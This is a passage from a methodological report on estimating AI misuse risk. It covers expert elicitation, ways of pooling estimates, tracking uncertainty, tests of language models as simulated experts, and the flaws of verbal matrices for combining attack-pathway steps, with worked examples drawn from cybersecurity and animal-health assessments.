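The panel also needs to understand AI. *A Methodology* expects this to be harder in biology than in cybersecurity, because biology has less in common with AI and fewer people may know both fields. One remedy is to tell specialists in the harm what the AI system can do. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. The experts were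 told the hardest task the model could solve from a standard set of hacking puzzles, so they didn't have to know how good current models were at hacking. They did have to judge what solving such puzzles implies about real crime, and their disagreement about this shaped the results.

Recruitment narrows the panel further. Murray and colleagues invited 20 people; 11 accepted and 7 answered every question. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 9 of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part. Those who agree may have more spare time or stronger views about AI than those who refuse, and an assessor has little chance of detecting such differences in panels this small.

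Forecasters with good records on other questions can also contribute, though they may not understand laboratory work. The biorisk survey asked both forecasters and specialists for estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling*, forecasters led the discussion and questioned the experts' reasoning, which relies more on skill with probabilities than on knowledge of cybercrime.

### Writing a question with one meaning

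Experts who read a question differently give different numbers even if they agree about the world. Participants in the malware study wanted to know how well defended the target was, how skilled the criminals were at using language models, and how long they had to succeed. It was also unclear whether a model that "can solve" a task does so every time or only once in several tries. After the workshop, Murray and colleagues confirmed that two experts had misread the question, and they dropped those experts' answers. *A Methodology* later clarified "can solve" by defining a solvable task as one that the model completes more than nine times out of ten.

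In the running example of a criminal group extorting money from a firm, the question "How likely is the group to spread through the network?" would have the same problem. A better version might read: "A criminal group without AI assistance has gained access to the network of a firm with 300 employees and ordinary commercial security software. In how many of 100 such cases would the group gain control of enough machines to halt the firm's operations within 30 days?" This version specifies the actor, the target, the step already completed, the time limit and what counts as success. Experts also answer it with a count out of 100, which many people find easier to picture than a probability.

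The order of the questions and a stated starting figure can also influence the answers. Participants in the malware study saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. An assessor can shuffle the order, or give different experts different orders and compare the results. Murray and colleagues also told everyone that the group's chance of success without AI was 25 per cent. Such a figure keeps experts from imagining different starting points, but it can also pull their answers too close to it. In the first round for the easiest puzzle, six of the seven recorded estimates were within 10 points of 25 per cent (25, 25.5, 27, 28, 30 and 35), and the seventh was 75 per cent. The cluster may reflect good judgement, since an easy puzzle should imply little help from AI, or it may be an effect of the number the experts had just read.

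### Private estimates, discussion and revision

The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, collects judgements in rounds. Panel members answer privately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, usually without learning who gave which answer. Privacy keeps a senior or confident member from deciding the group's answer. The method also works with large groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) used three rounds with 272 experts, who rated 24 AI risks.

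The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adapts Delphi for smaller panels whose members talk to each other. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) recommends it to conservation researchers. According to Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018), a diverse group of experts first clarify what the questions mean and give private estimates. They then compare their answers and discuss the differences with a facilitator. Finally, they revise their estimates privately, and the assessor combines the revised figures.

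Each private estimate answers a four-part question:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The protocol uses this format to reduce overconfidence. People who start with a best guess tend to add a narrow margin around it, and thinking about the extremes first can widen that margin. The fourth part lets experts choose the width of their own range, so the assessor has to convert the ranges to the same confidence level before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 per cent, with a range from 10 to 40 and 60 per cent confidence. A simple way to convert this to 90 per cent confidence is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives a range from 5 to 50.

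This shortcut can fail for probabilities near zero. If an expert gives a best guess of 2 per cent, a lowest value of 0.5 per cent and 50 per cent confidence, stretching the range by a factor of 1.8 puts its lower end below zero. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* avoids the problem by fitting each expert's answers to a curve that can't go below 0 or above 1.

Delphi panels often aim for consensus, as they did in two animal-health assessments that Horigan and colleagues found. IDEA does not require agreement. Murray and colleagues explain that its discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous language, encourage critical thinking and share evidence, and that the assessor then uses arithmetic to combine any estimates that still differ.

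In the published estimates, the expert who first gave 75 per cent for the easiest puzzle gave 30 per cent after five minutes of discussion, and the panel's range narrowed from 25–75 to 25.5–30. The discussion may have corrected a misunderstanding, or the expert may have given way to the majority. The expert left no written reason, so readers can't tell which. Asking experts to explain every large revision would make it easier to distinguish the two.

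Murray and colleagues split the panel into two groups, because groups of more than five tend to waste some members' opinions. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard puzzles. The other thought that the puzzles were tidy, isolated problems, unlike real malware development, and that using a model well is a rare skill. For the fourth puzzle, the first group's estimates moved from between 40 and 60 per cent to between 55 and 60. The second group's moved from 32 and 35 to 33 and 33. Discussion narrowed the differences within each group but left a gap of more than 20 points between the groups. With only one group, the assessor might have mistaken its agreement for knowledge. Running at least two is an easy way to guard against this.

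There is some evidence that the protocol helps when the answers later become known. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports that it improved the quality of judgements when 76 people in eight groups estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The protocol may also help with misuse pathways, but the reef study can't confirm that, because its participants were forecasting natural events rather than whether people would get past safeguards.

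### Pooling the estimates

The assessor now has several revised estimates for each step and usually needs a single one. Suppose five experts put the chance of completing a step at 0.1, 1, 1, 10 and 50 per cent. Four common rules for combining these estimates give very different answers.

| Rule | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| Mean | 12.4% |
| Median | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.5% |
| Performance-weighted mean | 2.8% |

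The mean of the five estimates is 12.4 per cent. Using the mean makes sense if the assessor thinks that one of the experts is right and gives each the same chance of being that one. But 10 of the 12.4 percentage points come from the expert who said 50 per cent, who may have spotted a route the others missed or may have misread the question.

The median is the middle estimate, so it doesn't depend on how far away the others are. It would still be 1 per cent if the highest estimate were 11 or 99 per cent.

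To find the geometric mean of odds, the assessor converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back to a probability. A tenfold difference in odds counts the same at either end of the scale, so a very high estimate affects the result less than it affects the mean, and a very low one affects it more. If the first expert had said 0.0001 per cent instead of 0.1, the mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 2.5 to 0.6 per cent. If any expert answers zero, the result is zero. This sensitivity to low estimates is a weakness when scoring misuse steps, because few people can tell whether a remote chance is one in a thousand or one in a million.

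Performance weighting gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. The table assumes weights of 40 per cent for each of the two experts who said 1 per cent, 20 per cent for the expert who said 10 per cent, and none for the other two. The method needs test questions that resemble the real ones, and it is hard to know whether any do for biological misuse.

None of these rules is right for every panel. It helps to choose one before seeing the estimates, because an assessor who chooses afterwards can pick the rule that gives the answer they want. It also helps to publish the individual estimates next to the pooled one. The five revised estimates for the malware study's fourth puzzle average 48 per cent, but no expert gave a number near that, and a reader who saw only the average would miss the split between the groups.

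The assessor also has to decide whether to pool the experts' scores before or after multiplying the steps. Suppose one expert gives two steps 0.9 each and another gives them 0.1 each. Averaging step by step gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Multiplying each expert's own scores first gives 0.81 and 0.01, which average to 0.41. Multiplying first keeps each expert's scores together, which matters because someone who expects attackers to do well at one step will often expect the same at the next. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* keeps them together by drawing all the values for each simulated attack from one expert, chosen at random with equal probability.

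### Recording uncertainty separately

A step can have a low score because good evidence shows that it rarely succeeds, or because the experts had no evidence and guessed low. These cases call for different responses, so the assessor should record uncertainty next to likelihood instead of adjusting the likelihood to allow for it. The British non-native species scheme does this with a second anchored scale, on which "low" confidence means about a 35 per cent chance or less of being correct, "medium" about 50 per cent, "high" about 80 per cent, and "very high" 90 per cent or more. A reader who sees "unlikely, low confidence" knows that more research could easily change the score.

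Horigan and colleagues found that few assessments include a method for combining the uncertainty of individual steps into one level for the whole pathway. One exception, an assessment of parasites in farmed salmon, uses the highest uncertainty of any step. Another option is to use the uncertainty of the step that determines the overall score, normally the one with the lowest score.

These rules can give different results in the running example. After gaining access, the group has a 0.4 chance of spreading, then 0.5 of disrupting operations and 0.5 of getting paid. Suppose experts are fairly sure about spread, with a range of 0.3 to 0.5, but unsure about payment, with a range of 0.1 to 0.9. The deciding-step rule gives low uncertainty because spread has the lowest score. But moving payment across its range changes the total ninefold, while doing the same for spread changes it by less than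 a factor of two. The highest-along-the-path rule correctly gives high uncertainty.

That rule overstates uncertainty when the experts are sure that some step almost never succeeds. If disruption were nearly impossible, doubts about payment would make no practical difference. The salmon assessment therefore makes an exception for a step with negligible probability and low uncertainty. With that exception, taking the highest uncertainty along the path is the safer of the two rules for verbal scores. On a long pathway, however, the result will nearly always be "high", because at least one step is usually poorly understood. Naming the uncertain steps is then more useful than reporting a single level.

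A third approach measures how much the experts disagree. An assessment of foot-and-mouth disease in Mongolia turned verbal scores into numbers from 1 (negligible) to 6 (very high) and calculated the average distance from the most common answer. If five experts gave 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5, the distances would be 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3, and the average 0.8. The assessors then sorted these averages into three uncertainty levels, using cut-offs they chose themselves.

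Disagreement among experts is easy to calculate, but it is a poor substitute for asking them how unsure they are. Five people who have read the same three papers may all give a step a score of 2 and still know very little about it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* found that experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, so an assessor shouldn't compare the two spreads directly.

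Experts' own ranges have faults too. If all the experts have seen the same evidence, one would expect those whose best guesses are far from the others' to give wider ranges. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* tested this by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the widest ranges always went with the most unusual guesses. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts barely adjusted their ranges. An expert with an unusual guess may still be right, so the test measures consistency more than accuracy. An assessor does best to report both the experts' ranges and the spread between their best guesses, because each can reveal doubt that the other does not.

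### Language models as simulated experts

According to *A Methodology*, a full elicitation can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of skills, and it yields scores for one scenario. Some researchers have therefore tried replacing the panel with a language model. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that models were trained on much of the literature an expert would use and have done reasonably well on forecasting questions. If that knowledge and skill carry over to risk estimates, assessors could obtain thousands of estimates, repeat them when threats change, and inspect the reasoning behind each one.

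*Toward Quantitative Modeling* compares estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, with those of the nine human experts on the same ransomware scenario. The researchers gave the model five written profiles of cybersecurity specialists. Under each profile, the model analysed the hardest task that a hypothetical AI system could solve, proposed an estimate, examined its own range and gave a final answer.

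The simulated panel's step probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15 per cent. The panel did worse on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, where its estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If a model put the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack each 70 per cent below the human figure, their product would be 97 per cent lower. In the actual comparison, the humans' estimate of how much AI increases total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

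The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did. This could reflect real agreement, but the five profiles ran on one model and shared its training and blind spots, so their estimates were not independent and their narrow spread would be a poor measure of uncertainty. They sometimes estimated that an AI system able to solve harder tasks would provide less help, even though the instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones. A second round of estimates, which usually improves the results of human panels, made no significant difference.

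*A Methodology* describes an earlier comparison in which the simulated estimates closely matched one of two human groups in both trend and reasoning. This is limited support, because the human groups disagreed and a model that matches one will miss the other. The same work found that the model gave similar answers when the researchers used two different sets of test tasks to describe an AI system's ability. Such consistency is necessary, but it does not show that the answers are correct.

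Agreement with a human panel would not show that simulated experts are accurate either, since nobody has checked the humans' answers against real attacks. The evidence so far supports using simulated experts to draft step probabilities or to find the steps a human panel should focus on, but not to estimate the number of attackers or the scale of the harm. Because too few specialists were available, *Toward Quantitative Modeling* nevertheless used simulated experts for all the estimates of AI's effect in eight of its nine scenarios, with one human expert checking for implausible values.

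## Combining steps that must all succeed

### The lowest-score rule

Once the experts have scored each step, the assessor has to combine the scores into one for the whole chain. If the scores are numbers, the assessor multiplies them. Verbal scores such as "low" and "medium" can't be multiplied, so they need another rule. The most common one relies on the fact that a chain of conditional steps can't be likelier than its least likely step. A probability is never greater than 1, so each added step lowers the probability of the chain or leaves it unchanged. For example, steps of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 give 0.126, and even if the first and third were certain, the result would only rise to 0.2.

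This limit holds even if experts forget to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Completing the chain requires completing every step, so the chance of completing the chain can't exceed the chance of completing any one step. In the earlier example of skilled and unskilled actors, the true chance of completing the attack was 0.074, below the average chance of 0.18 for any one step.

The lowest-score rule takes this upper limit as the estimate. It gives a chain of conditional steps the score of its lowest-scored step, so "high", "low" and "medium" combine to "low". *Rapidly assessing the risks of infectious diseases to wildlife species* (Beauvais, Zuther and colleagues, 2019) used the rule to judge which livestock diseases might reach the saiga, an endangered antelope in Kazakhstan. A disease had to be present in local livestock, and the saiga had to be both exposed and susceptible to it.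 The pathway's score was the lowest of the scores for these three steps.

Many assessors put the rule in a combination matrix, a lookup table that turns two verbal scores into one. Horigan and colleagues reprint one of the most widely used, which has six levels. They take it from a later study that credits it to *A qualitative risk assessment methodology for scientific expert panels* (Dufour, Plee and colleagues, 2011). In the table below, N stands for negligible, EL for extremely low, VL for very low, L for low, M for medium and H for high.

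| | N | EL | VL | L | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **N** | N | N | N | N | N | N |
| **EL** | N | EL | EL | EL | EL | EL |
| **VL** | N | EL | VL | VL | VL | VL |
| **L** | N | EL | VL | L | L | L |
| **M** | N | EL | VL | L | M | M |
| **H** | N | EL | VL | L | M | H |

For a longer chain, the assessor looks up the first two steps in the matrix, then looks up that result with the third step, and so on to the end of the chain. With this matrix, the final score is always the lowest score in the chain.

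### How far the rule overstates

The lowest-score rule is exact only if every step except the lowest is certain to succeed. Otherwise the true probability is lower, sometimes by a lot. *Assessment of low pathogenic avian influenza virus transmission via raw poultry meat*, an opinion from the European Food Safety Authority, defines "very unlikely" as a probability above 1 per cent and up to 2 per cent. It gives two "very unlikely" steps a combined score of "very unlikely", as the rule would. But the probability that both steps succeed is at most 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent, so a combined score of above 1 per cent is at least 25 times too high.

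The example of a criminal group extorting money from a firm has the same problem. The group has a 0.44 chance of getting in by at least one of its two routes (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), and the later steps have probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. On the British scale for non-native species, adapted to a single attempt, all four probabilities count as "moderately likely" (33 to 66 per cent). The lowest-score rule therefore gives the whole attack the same rating, but the product of the probabilities is 0.44 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.044, which is "very unlikely".

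The rule overrates every chain of three or more "moderately likely" steps on this scale. Even if three steps were all at 0.66, the top of the "moderately likely" band, their product would be 0.29, which is "unlikely".

The rule can rank pathways incorrectly because it overrates some more than others, depending on the steps it ignores. For example, one pathway might have one step at 0.30 and three at 0.95, while another has four steps at 0.35.

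| Pathway | Product | Correct score | Score under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.26 | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.015 | Very unlikely | Moderately likely |

The rule ranks the second pathway above the first, although the first is about 17 times as likely to succeed. An assessor who used these scores to decide which pathway to guard against first would choose the wrong one.

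Under the lowest-score rule, the result can also change when the assessor describes the same attack in more detail. A step with a probability of 0.2 is rated "unlikely". If the assessor splits it into two steps of 0.45 each, the product is still about 0.2, but both steps are now "moderately likely", and so is their combined score. Splitting a hard step can therefore make an attack look more likely, whereas in the multiple-stage fallacy, adding steps makes an attack look less likely than it is.

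### Changes the rule can't detect

*Semi-quantitative risk characterization*, a food safety chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, shows how much information the rule of taking the lowest score discards. It uses a scale of five bands, each 0.2 wide. If a person has a 0.3 chance of exposure to a microbe and a 0.7 chance of illness once exposed, the lowest score gives the band from 0.2 to 0.4, which happens to be right because the product is 0.21. But the combined score would be the same if the chance of illness after exposure were anything from 0.2 to 1. The chapter concludes that taking the minimum generally overestimates the risk.

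This insensitivity matters most when an assessor scores the same pathway before and after a change. In *Using qualitative risk assessment to re-evaluate the veterinary fence paradigm*, Rosen, Atkinson and colleagues (2026) made 20 such assessments for southern African fences that separate cattle from wildlife and from cattle across the border. They used a matrix based on the principle that a product can't exceed its lower factor, and found that removing sections of the fences did not raise the risk of any disease they considered.

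One of the pathways was the spread of foot-and-mouth disease from buffalo to cattle. Its lowest-scored step was effective contact between the two species, which Rosen and colleagues rated "very low" with or without the fence. They had evidence for this, since buffalo and cattle avoid each other even when researchers house them together. But once they rated that step "very low", the overall score could not rise above "very low", however many more buffalo crossed into cattle country. The unchanged score is therefore weaker evidence of an unchanged risk than it appears, and the case for an unchanged risk depends mostly on the evidence about contact between the animals.

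### Matrices that lower the score

Some assessors have tried to correct the overstatement by making two low scores combine into something lower. Horigan and colleagues reproduce two matrices of this kind. One comes from an assessment of whether wild birds would bring H5N1 bird flu into the United Kingdom. It has six levels (negligible, very low, low, medium, high and very high) and departs from the lowest-score rule in only three pairings:

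- low and low give very low
- low and very low give negligible
- very low and very low give negligible

The other comes from the assessment of farmed salmon described earlier. It lowers the score in more cases, including for steps in the middle and at the top of the scale. The columns show the score so far and the rows show the next step. The initials are the same as before, except that M now stands for moderate.

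| Next step | N | EL | VL | L | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **N** | N | N | N | N | N | N |
| **EL** | N | N | N to EL | EL | EL | EL |
| **VL** | N | N to VL | EL | EL | VL | VL |
| **L** | N | EL | EL | VL | VL | L |
| **M** | N | EL | VL | VL | L | M |
| **H** | N | EL | VL | L | M | M |

One cell looks like a misprint. For an "extremely low" step followed by a "very low" one, it gives a range that goes up to "very low", which is above the lower input. The range for the reverse order stops at "extremely low".

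The choice of matrix can change the result by several levels. The products in the table below use assumed probabilities of 0.9 for "high" and 0.1 for "low". For medium steps, the first row uses the extortion example's own probabilities and the last row uses 0.5. The ratings in the last row are Walsh's six for a biological attack (high, high, high, low, low and medium).

| Chain | Product | Lowest-score rule | Bird-flu matrix | Salmon matrix |
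|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion example, four medium steps | 0.044 | Medium | Medium | Very low |
| Four high steps | 0.66 | High | High | Moderate |
| Three low steps | 0.001 | Low | Negligible | Extremely low |
| Walsh's six steps | 0.004 | Low | Very low | Extremely low |

The bird-flu matrix doesn't lower the rating of the extortion example, because it makes no deduction for medium steps. The salmon matrix lowers that rating, but it also lowers the rating for four steps that nearly always succeed. For Walsh's chain, the same step ratings produce three different answers, and a reader who saw only the final rating could not tell how much of it came from the matrix. The two later matrices also use different scales. "Very low" is one level above "negligible" in the bird-flu matrix and two levels above it in the salmon matrix.

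### When order and grouping change the answer

The order in which steps are combined can change the result under the salmon matrix, for example in a chain with one moderate step and two low ones. Order makes no difference under multiplication, the lowest-score rule or the bird-flu matrix.

| Order of combination | First result | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, low, low | Very low | Extremely low |
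| Low, low, moderate | Very low | Very low |

The difference arises because a moderate step lowers a "low" score by one level but leaves a "very low" score unchanged. In the first chain, the moderate step lowers the score by one level and the last low step lowers it by another. In the second, the score is already "very low" before the moderate step, so that step has no effect.

Even if the steps are kept in the order in which they happen, the result can depend on how the assessor groups them. If the steps are moderate, low and low in that order, combining from left to right gives "extremely low". Combining the two low steps first gives "very low", and combining that with the moderate step still gives "very low". Assessors of animal disease often group steps. Rosen and colleagues, for example, worked out one score for a disease's entry and another for exposure, then combined the two. An assessor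 who uses a matrix like the salmon one has to fix the grouping in advance, because otherwise the result may depend on how the report divides the steps into sections.

### Long chains that sink

Matrices that mark down low scores can also mark them down too far. In the bird-flu matrix, any chain with three low steps ends at "negligible", whatever the later steps score. Whether that is reasonable depends on what "low" means. If a low step succeeds once in a thousand attempts, three of them all succeed once in a billion. If it succeeds 30 per cent of the time, all three succeed about once in 37 attempts, which few people would call negligible. The bird-flu assessment took "low" to mean "rare but could occur", which doesn't distinguish between these cases. Horigan and colleagues warn that the matrix could underestimate the risk of chains with only a few steps.

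Adding scores on a logarithmic scale can make a chain of steps look unlikely even when every step is easy, because even an easy step raises the total. FAO describes a scale on which a probability above 0.1 scores 1, a probability between 0.01 and 0.1 scores 2, and each further tenfold drop adds 1. Adding these scores approximates multiplying the probabilities. For example, steps at 0.2 and 0.004 score 1 and 3, for a total of 4, and the product of their probabilities, 0.0008, also scores 4.

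But a step with a probability of 0.5 also scores 1. If the second step has a probability of 0.003, which scores 3, the total is again 4, although the product, 0.0015, belongs in band 3. FAO describes this as overestimating the probability by one category. But a higher score on FAO's scale means a lower probability, so adding the scores underestimates it.

The error grows with each added step. The four steps in the extortion example each score 1, for a total of 4, which means a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The true probability, 0.044, is at least 44 times higher. Five steps that each had a 0.95 probability of success would total 5, or less than 1 in 10,000, although an attacker would complete all five 77 per cent of the time. Even with excellent evidence that each step was easy, an expert who added the scores would place the whole chain in the scale's lowest band of probability.

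Fractional scores, which FAO allows, can remove this error. If each score is the exact base-10 logarithm of the step's probability, with the sign reversed, then a probability of 0.5 scores about 0.30 and 0.95 scores about 0.02. Adding these scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the assessor no longer needs the bands.

### The NIST table

The 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the US standards institute, contains a well-known combination matrix for cybersecurity. The assessor first rates how likely an adversary is to start an attack, then how likely the attack is to cause harm once it has started. Each rating covers a range on a scale from 0 to 100: very low is 0 to 4, low 5 to 20, moderate 21 to 79, high 80 to 95, and very high 96 to 100. The table gives the overall likelihood, with the chance of an attack in the rows and the chance that it causes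 harm in the columns. The five levels are abbreviated from VL (very low) to VH (very high).

| Attack starts | VL | L | M | H | VH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VH** | L | M | H | VH | VH |
| **H** | L | M | M | H | VH |
| **M** | L | L | M | M | H |
| **L** | VL | L | L | M | M |
| **VL** | VL | VL | L | L | L |

An attack has to start before it can cause harm, so the overall likelihood should never exceed the lower of the two inputs, but it does in 14 of the table's 25 cells. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* gives the example of attacks meant to take a website offline. A "moderate" chance of an attack and a "very high" chance that it succeeds give a "high" chance of downtime, which makes downtime caused by attacks likelier than the attacks. If the ranges are percentages, the product of these two inputs can't exceed 79 per cent, and "high" starts at 80.

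A footnote in the NIST guide defines "likelihood" as a score based on evidence, experience and judgement, not likelihood in the strict sense. The FAIR Institute, which promotes a competing method, replies that people are likely to read a scale from 0 to 100 as a probability. It also points out that the guide gives no separate scale for the overall likelihood, so "high" should mean the same for the result as for the inputs. The FAIR Institute's *Examining a Defense of NIST 800-30* says that Richard Goyette, a reader who defended the guide, assumed that numerical estimates require a large amount of past data. Even if they did, the table would still be wrong, because harmful attacks can't outnumber attacks.

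To repair the table, the institute proposes multiplying the lowest values of the two ranges, then the highest, and choosing the band that contains the midpoint between the two products. For two "high" ratings, this gives 64 and about 90 per cent, with a midpoint of 77, which is "moderate". Applied to every cell, this method gives the same results as the lowest-score rule, except that two "high" ratings become "moderate" and two "low" ratings become "very low". Two "moderate" ratings still give "moderate", so the repaired table, like the lowest-score rule, would overrate a long chain of moderate steps.

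The original NIST table behaves roughly like an average, which doesn't suit an attack and its success because both are necessary for harm. An average can suit other questions. Holt, Leach and colleagues, in *Eliciting and combining decision criteria using a limited palette of utility functions*, designed five matrices for assessing plant pests, ranging from one that takes the lower score to one that takes the higher. They use the lower score when both conditions are necessary, as when a pest needs a suitable climate and suitable physical conditions to establish itself. They use a form of average for factors that influence an outcome without deciding it, such as crop management and natural predators.

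### Why assessors still use the rule

The lowest-score rule is quick, which matters a lot when a decision can't wait. A draft of the European opinion on bird flu in poultry meat was due within a month, too soon for a structured survey of experts. Dufour and colleagues report that a French animal-health panel adopted a verbal method because it had little relevant data and very short deadlines. The rule is also transparent, because anyone who has the step scores can check the combined score by eye.

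If the step scores are right, the rule can also err only by overstating how likely an attack is, which an assessor may prefer when the harm is an epidemic. It also offers some protection against the multiple-stage fallacy. Adding ten "moderately likely" steps to a pathway can shrink a product to almost nothing, but it can't push the rule's combined score below "moderately likely". This caution is useful for deciding whether a pathway can be ruled out. It is much less useful for ranking pathways, because the rule overstates the likelihood of some far more than others.

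The rule also directs attention to the step that limits the attack. Rosen and colleagues call such steps "risk bottlenecks" and use them to summarise their 20 assessments. In Walsh's biological chain, the bottlenecks are creating the pathogen and testing it, so evidence that either had become easier would deserve close attention. The extortion example has no bottleneck because all four steps have the same score, so the rule gives no reason to examine one before another.

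### Using a matrix safely

Horigan and colleagues report a suggestion that assessors use matrices only to illustrate results, not to calculate likelihoods. An assessor could multiply the probabilities first, then place each pathway on a grid of likelihood and severity so readers can compare them. Some animal-health assessors avoid matrices altogether, because a table can make subjective scores look more scientific than they are. They describe the evidence for each step in prose and state an overall level. This avoids mechanical errors but makes it harder for readers to see how the assessor reached the conclusion.

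An assessor who does use a matrix to calculate can keep the error small by using only one lookup, and should multiply numbers for longer chains. On the British scale, combining two steps with the lowest-score rule gives a result at most one band too high. A third step can make it two bands too high. Three steps at 0.4, for example, come out as "moderately likely" although their product is 0.064. Leaving out steps that almost always succeed can shorten a chain without changing the result much, since even three steps at 0.95 lower the product by only a seventh.

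The assessor should also publish the matrix, the meaning of each level, every step score and the order in which the scores were combined. A reader can then rerun the calculation with a different matrix and check whether the conclusion changes. For Walsh's chain, the results would range from "low" to "extremely low". Horigan and colleagues see nothing inherently wrong with designing a new matrix for a particular assessment, provided it suits the pathway and the assessor applies it consistently.

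The most useful safeguard is to compare the combined score with the product of the steps' probabilities, which can be judgements. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* multiplies hypothetical probabilities of 30, 20 and 5 per cent for conditions that must all hold for a chemical to harm people. If the experts have given only words, the assessor can multiply the lower ends of the corresponding probability bands, then the upper ends. Four "moderately likely" steps give a range from 0.33⁴ to 0.66⁴, or about 1 to 19 per cent. A combined score of "moderately likely" lies outside that range, so the assessor should reject it.

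The range widens with each added step. The top of the "moderately likely" band is twice its bottom, so each step rated that way doubles the ratio between the upper and lower products. After ten such steps, the upper product is about 1,000 times the lower one. With a range that wide, the assessor needs to ask the experts for numbers.

A separate overall judgement provides another check. In the European plant-health scheme for which Holt and colleagues built their matrices, assessors answer about 50 questions in four sections and give each section a summary rating of their own. They then compare that rating with the output of the matrices and investigate any mismatch, which Holt and colleagues treat as a useful sign that the case may differ from the general pattern. An assessor of misuse could ask experts for an overall score before showing them the combined one. If the experts call an attack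 "very unlikely" and the matrix gives "moderately likely", as it does in the extortion example, the assessor should check the step scores, the matrix and the experts' overall view for errors.

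## Combining independent steps, alternative routes and repeated attempts

### Three cases behind one word

Adding a second way into the firm, or a second firm to attack, usually makes the harm more likely, which adding a required step can never do. An assessor therefore needs other rules for additional routes and targets. The animal-health literature tends to call all such cases "independent" to distinguish them from conditional steps, but the word covers at least three situations.

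| Case | In the extortion example | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Factors that jointly shape one step | The group's skill and the firm's defences both affect spread | One score for the step that allows for both |
| Alternative routes to one step | The group can deceive an employee or exploit a software flaw | The chance that at least one route works |
| Repeated attempts | The group attacks 50 firms in a year | The chance of at least one success, or the expected number |

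Even when two events are statistically independent, an assessor needs to know whether the harm requires both or only one before choosing a rule for combining their probabilities. If two access routes are independent and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 of working, the chance that both work is 0.06 and the chance that at least one works is 0.44.

Horigan and colleagues apply "independent" to factors that contribute to a single step, but they also use it more loosely, describing the likelihood of each step in a conditional chain as independent of the previous step. This can confuse readers, because a step in such a chain can't happen unless the previous one did. An assessor who finds the word in a published method therefore has to check what the scored events are before using the matrix.

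### The African swine fever matrix

The best-known matrix for independent steps comes from a study of African swine fever, a viral disease of pigs and wild boar. *Qualitative risk assessment in a data-scarce environment* (Wieland, Dhollander and colleagues, 2011) describes how a working group of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assessed the disease for the European Commission. The group had to judge whether the disease would stay endemic (constantly present) in Russia and the countries of the southern Caucasus, and whether it would become endemic in the European Union if it arrived there.

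Data were scarce, so the group divided the problem into key steps, each with several sub-steps, and scored them from existing data or expert opinion. It then used one matrix for conditional steps, which followed the lowest-score rule, and another for independent steps, which was adapted from an earlier matrix by Zepeda. Horigan and colleagues reproduce the second matrix. In the version below, N means negligible, L low, M moderate and H high.

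| | N | L | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **N** | N | L | L | M |
| **L** | L | L | M | M |
| **M** | L | M | M | H |
| **H** | M | M | H | H |

If the four levels are numbered 1 to 4, each cell in the matrix is the average of its two inputs, rounded up where necessary. The matrix was adopted because the lowest-score rule never lets a later step raise the score, and sometimes a later step should. Horigan and colleagues give the example of a disease spreading, which increases the number of infected animals and therefore the overall risk. Under the matrix, "low" followed by "high" gives "moderate".

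The matrix fails when the two inputs are alternative routes. It combines "high" and "negligible" into "moderate", but the chance that at least one of two routes succeeds is never lower than the chance that the likelier one does. A burglar who nearly always gets in through the door is no less likely to get in because the house also has a barred window. Six of the 16 cells rate the combination below the higher input. None rates it above the higher input, although two fairly good routes often give a much higher chance of success than one.

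Adding more "negligible" routes makes the error worse. Combining a "high" route with a "negligible" one gives "moderate", and combining that result with a second "negligible" route gives "low". If the assessor combines the two "negligible" routes first, the final answer is "moderate". The result therefore depends on the order of combination and on routes that hardly matter.

Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022), in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, note that assessors usually want conservative estimates, which may exceed the actual risk but shouldn't fall below it. Averaging the scores of alternative routes can produce an estimate below the actual risk even when every route's score is correct.

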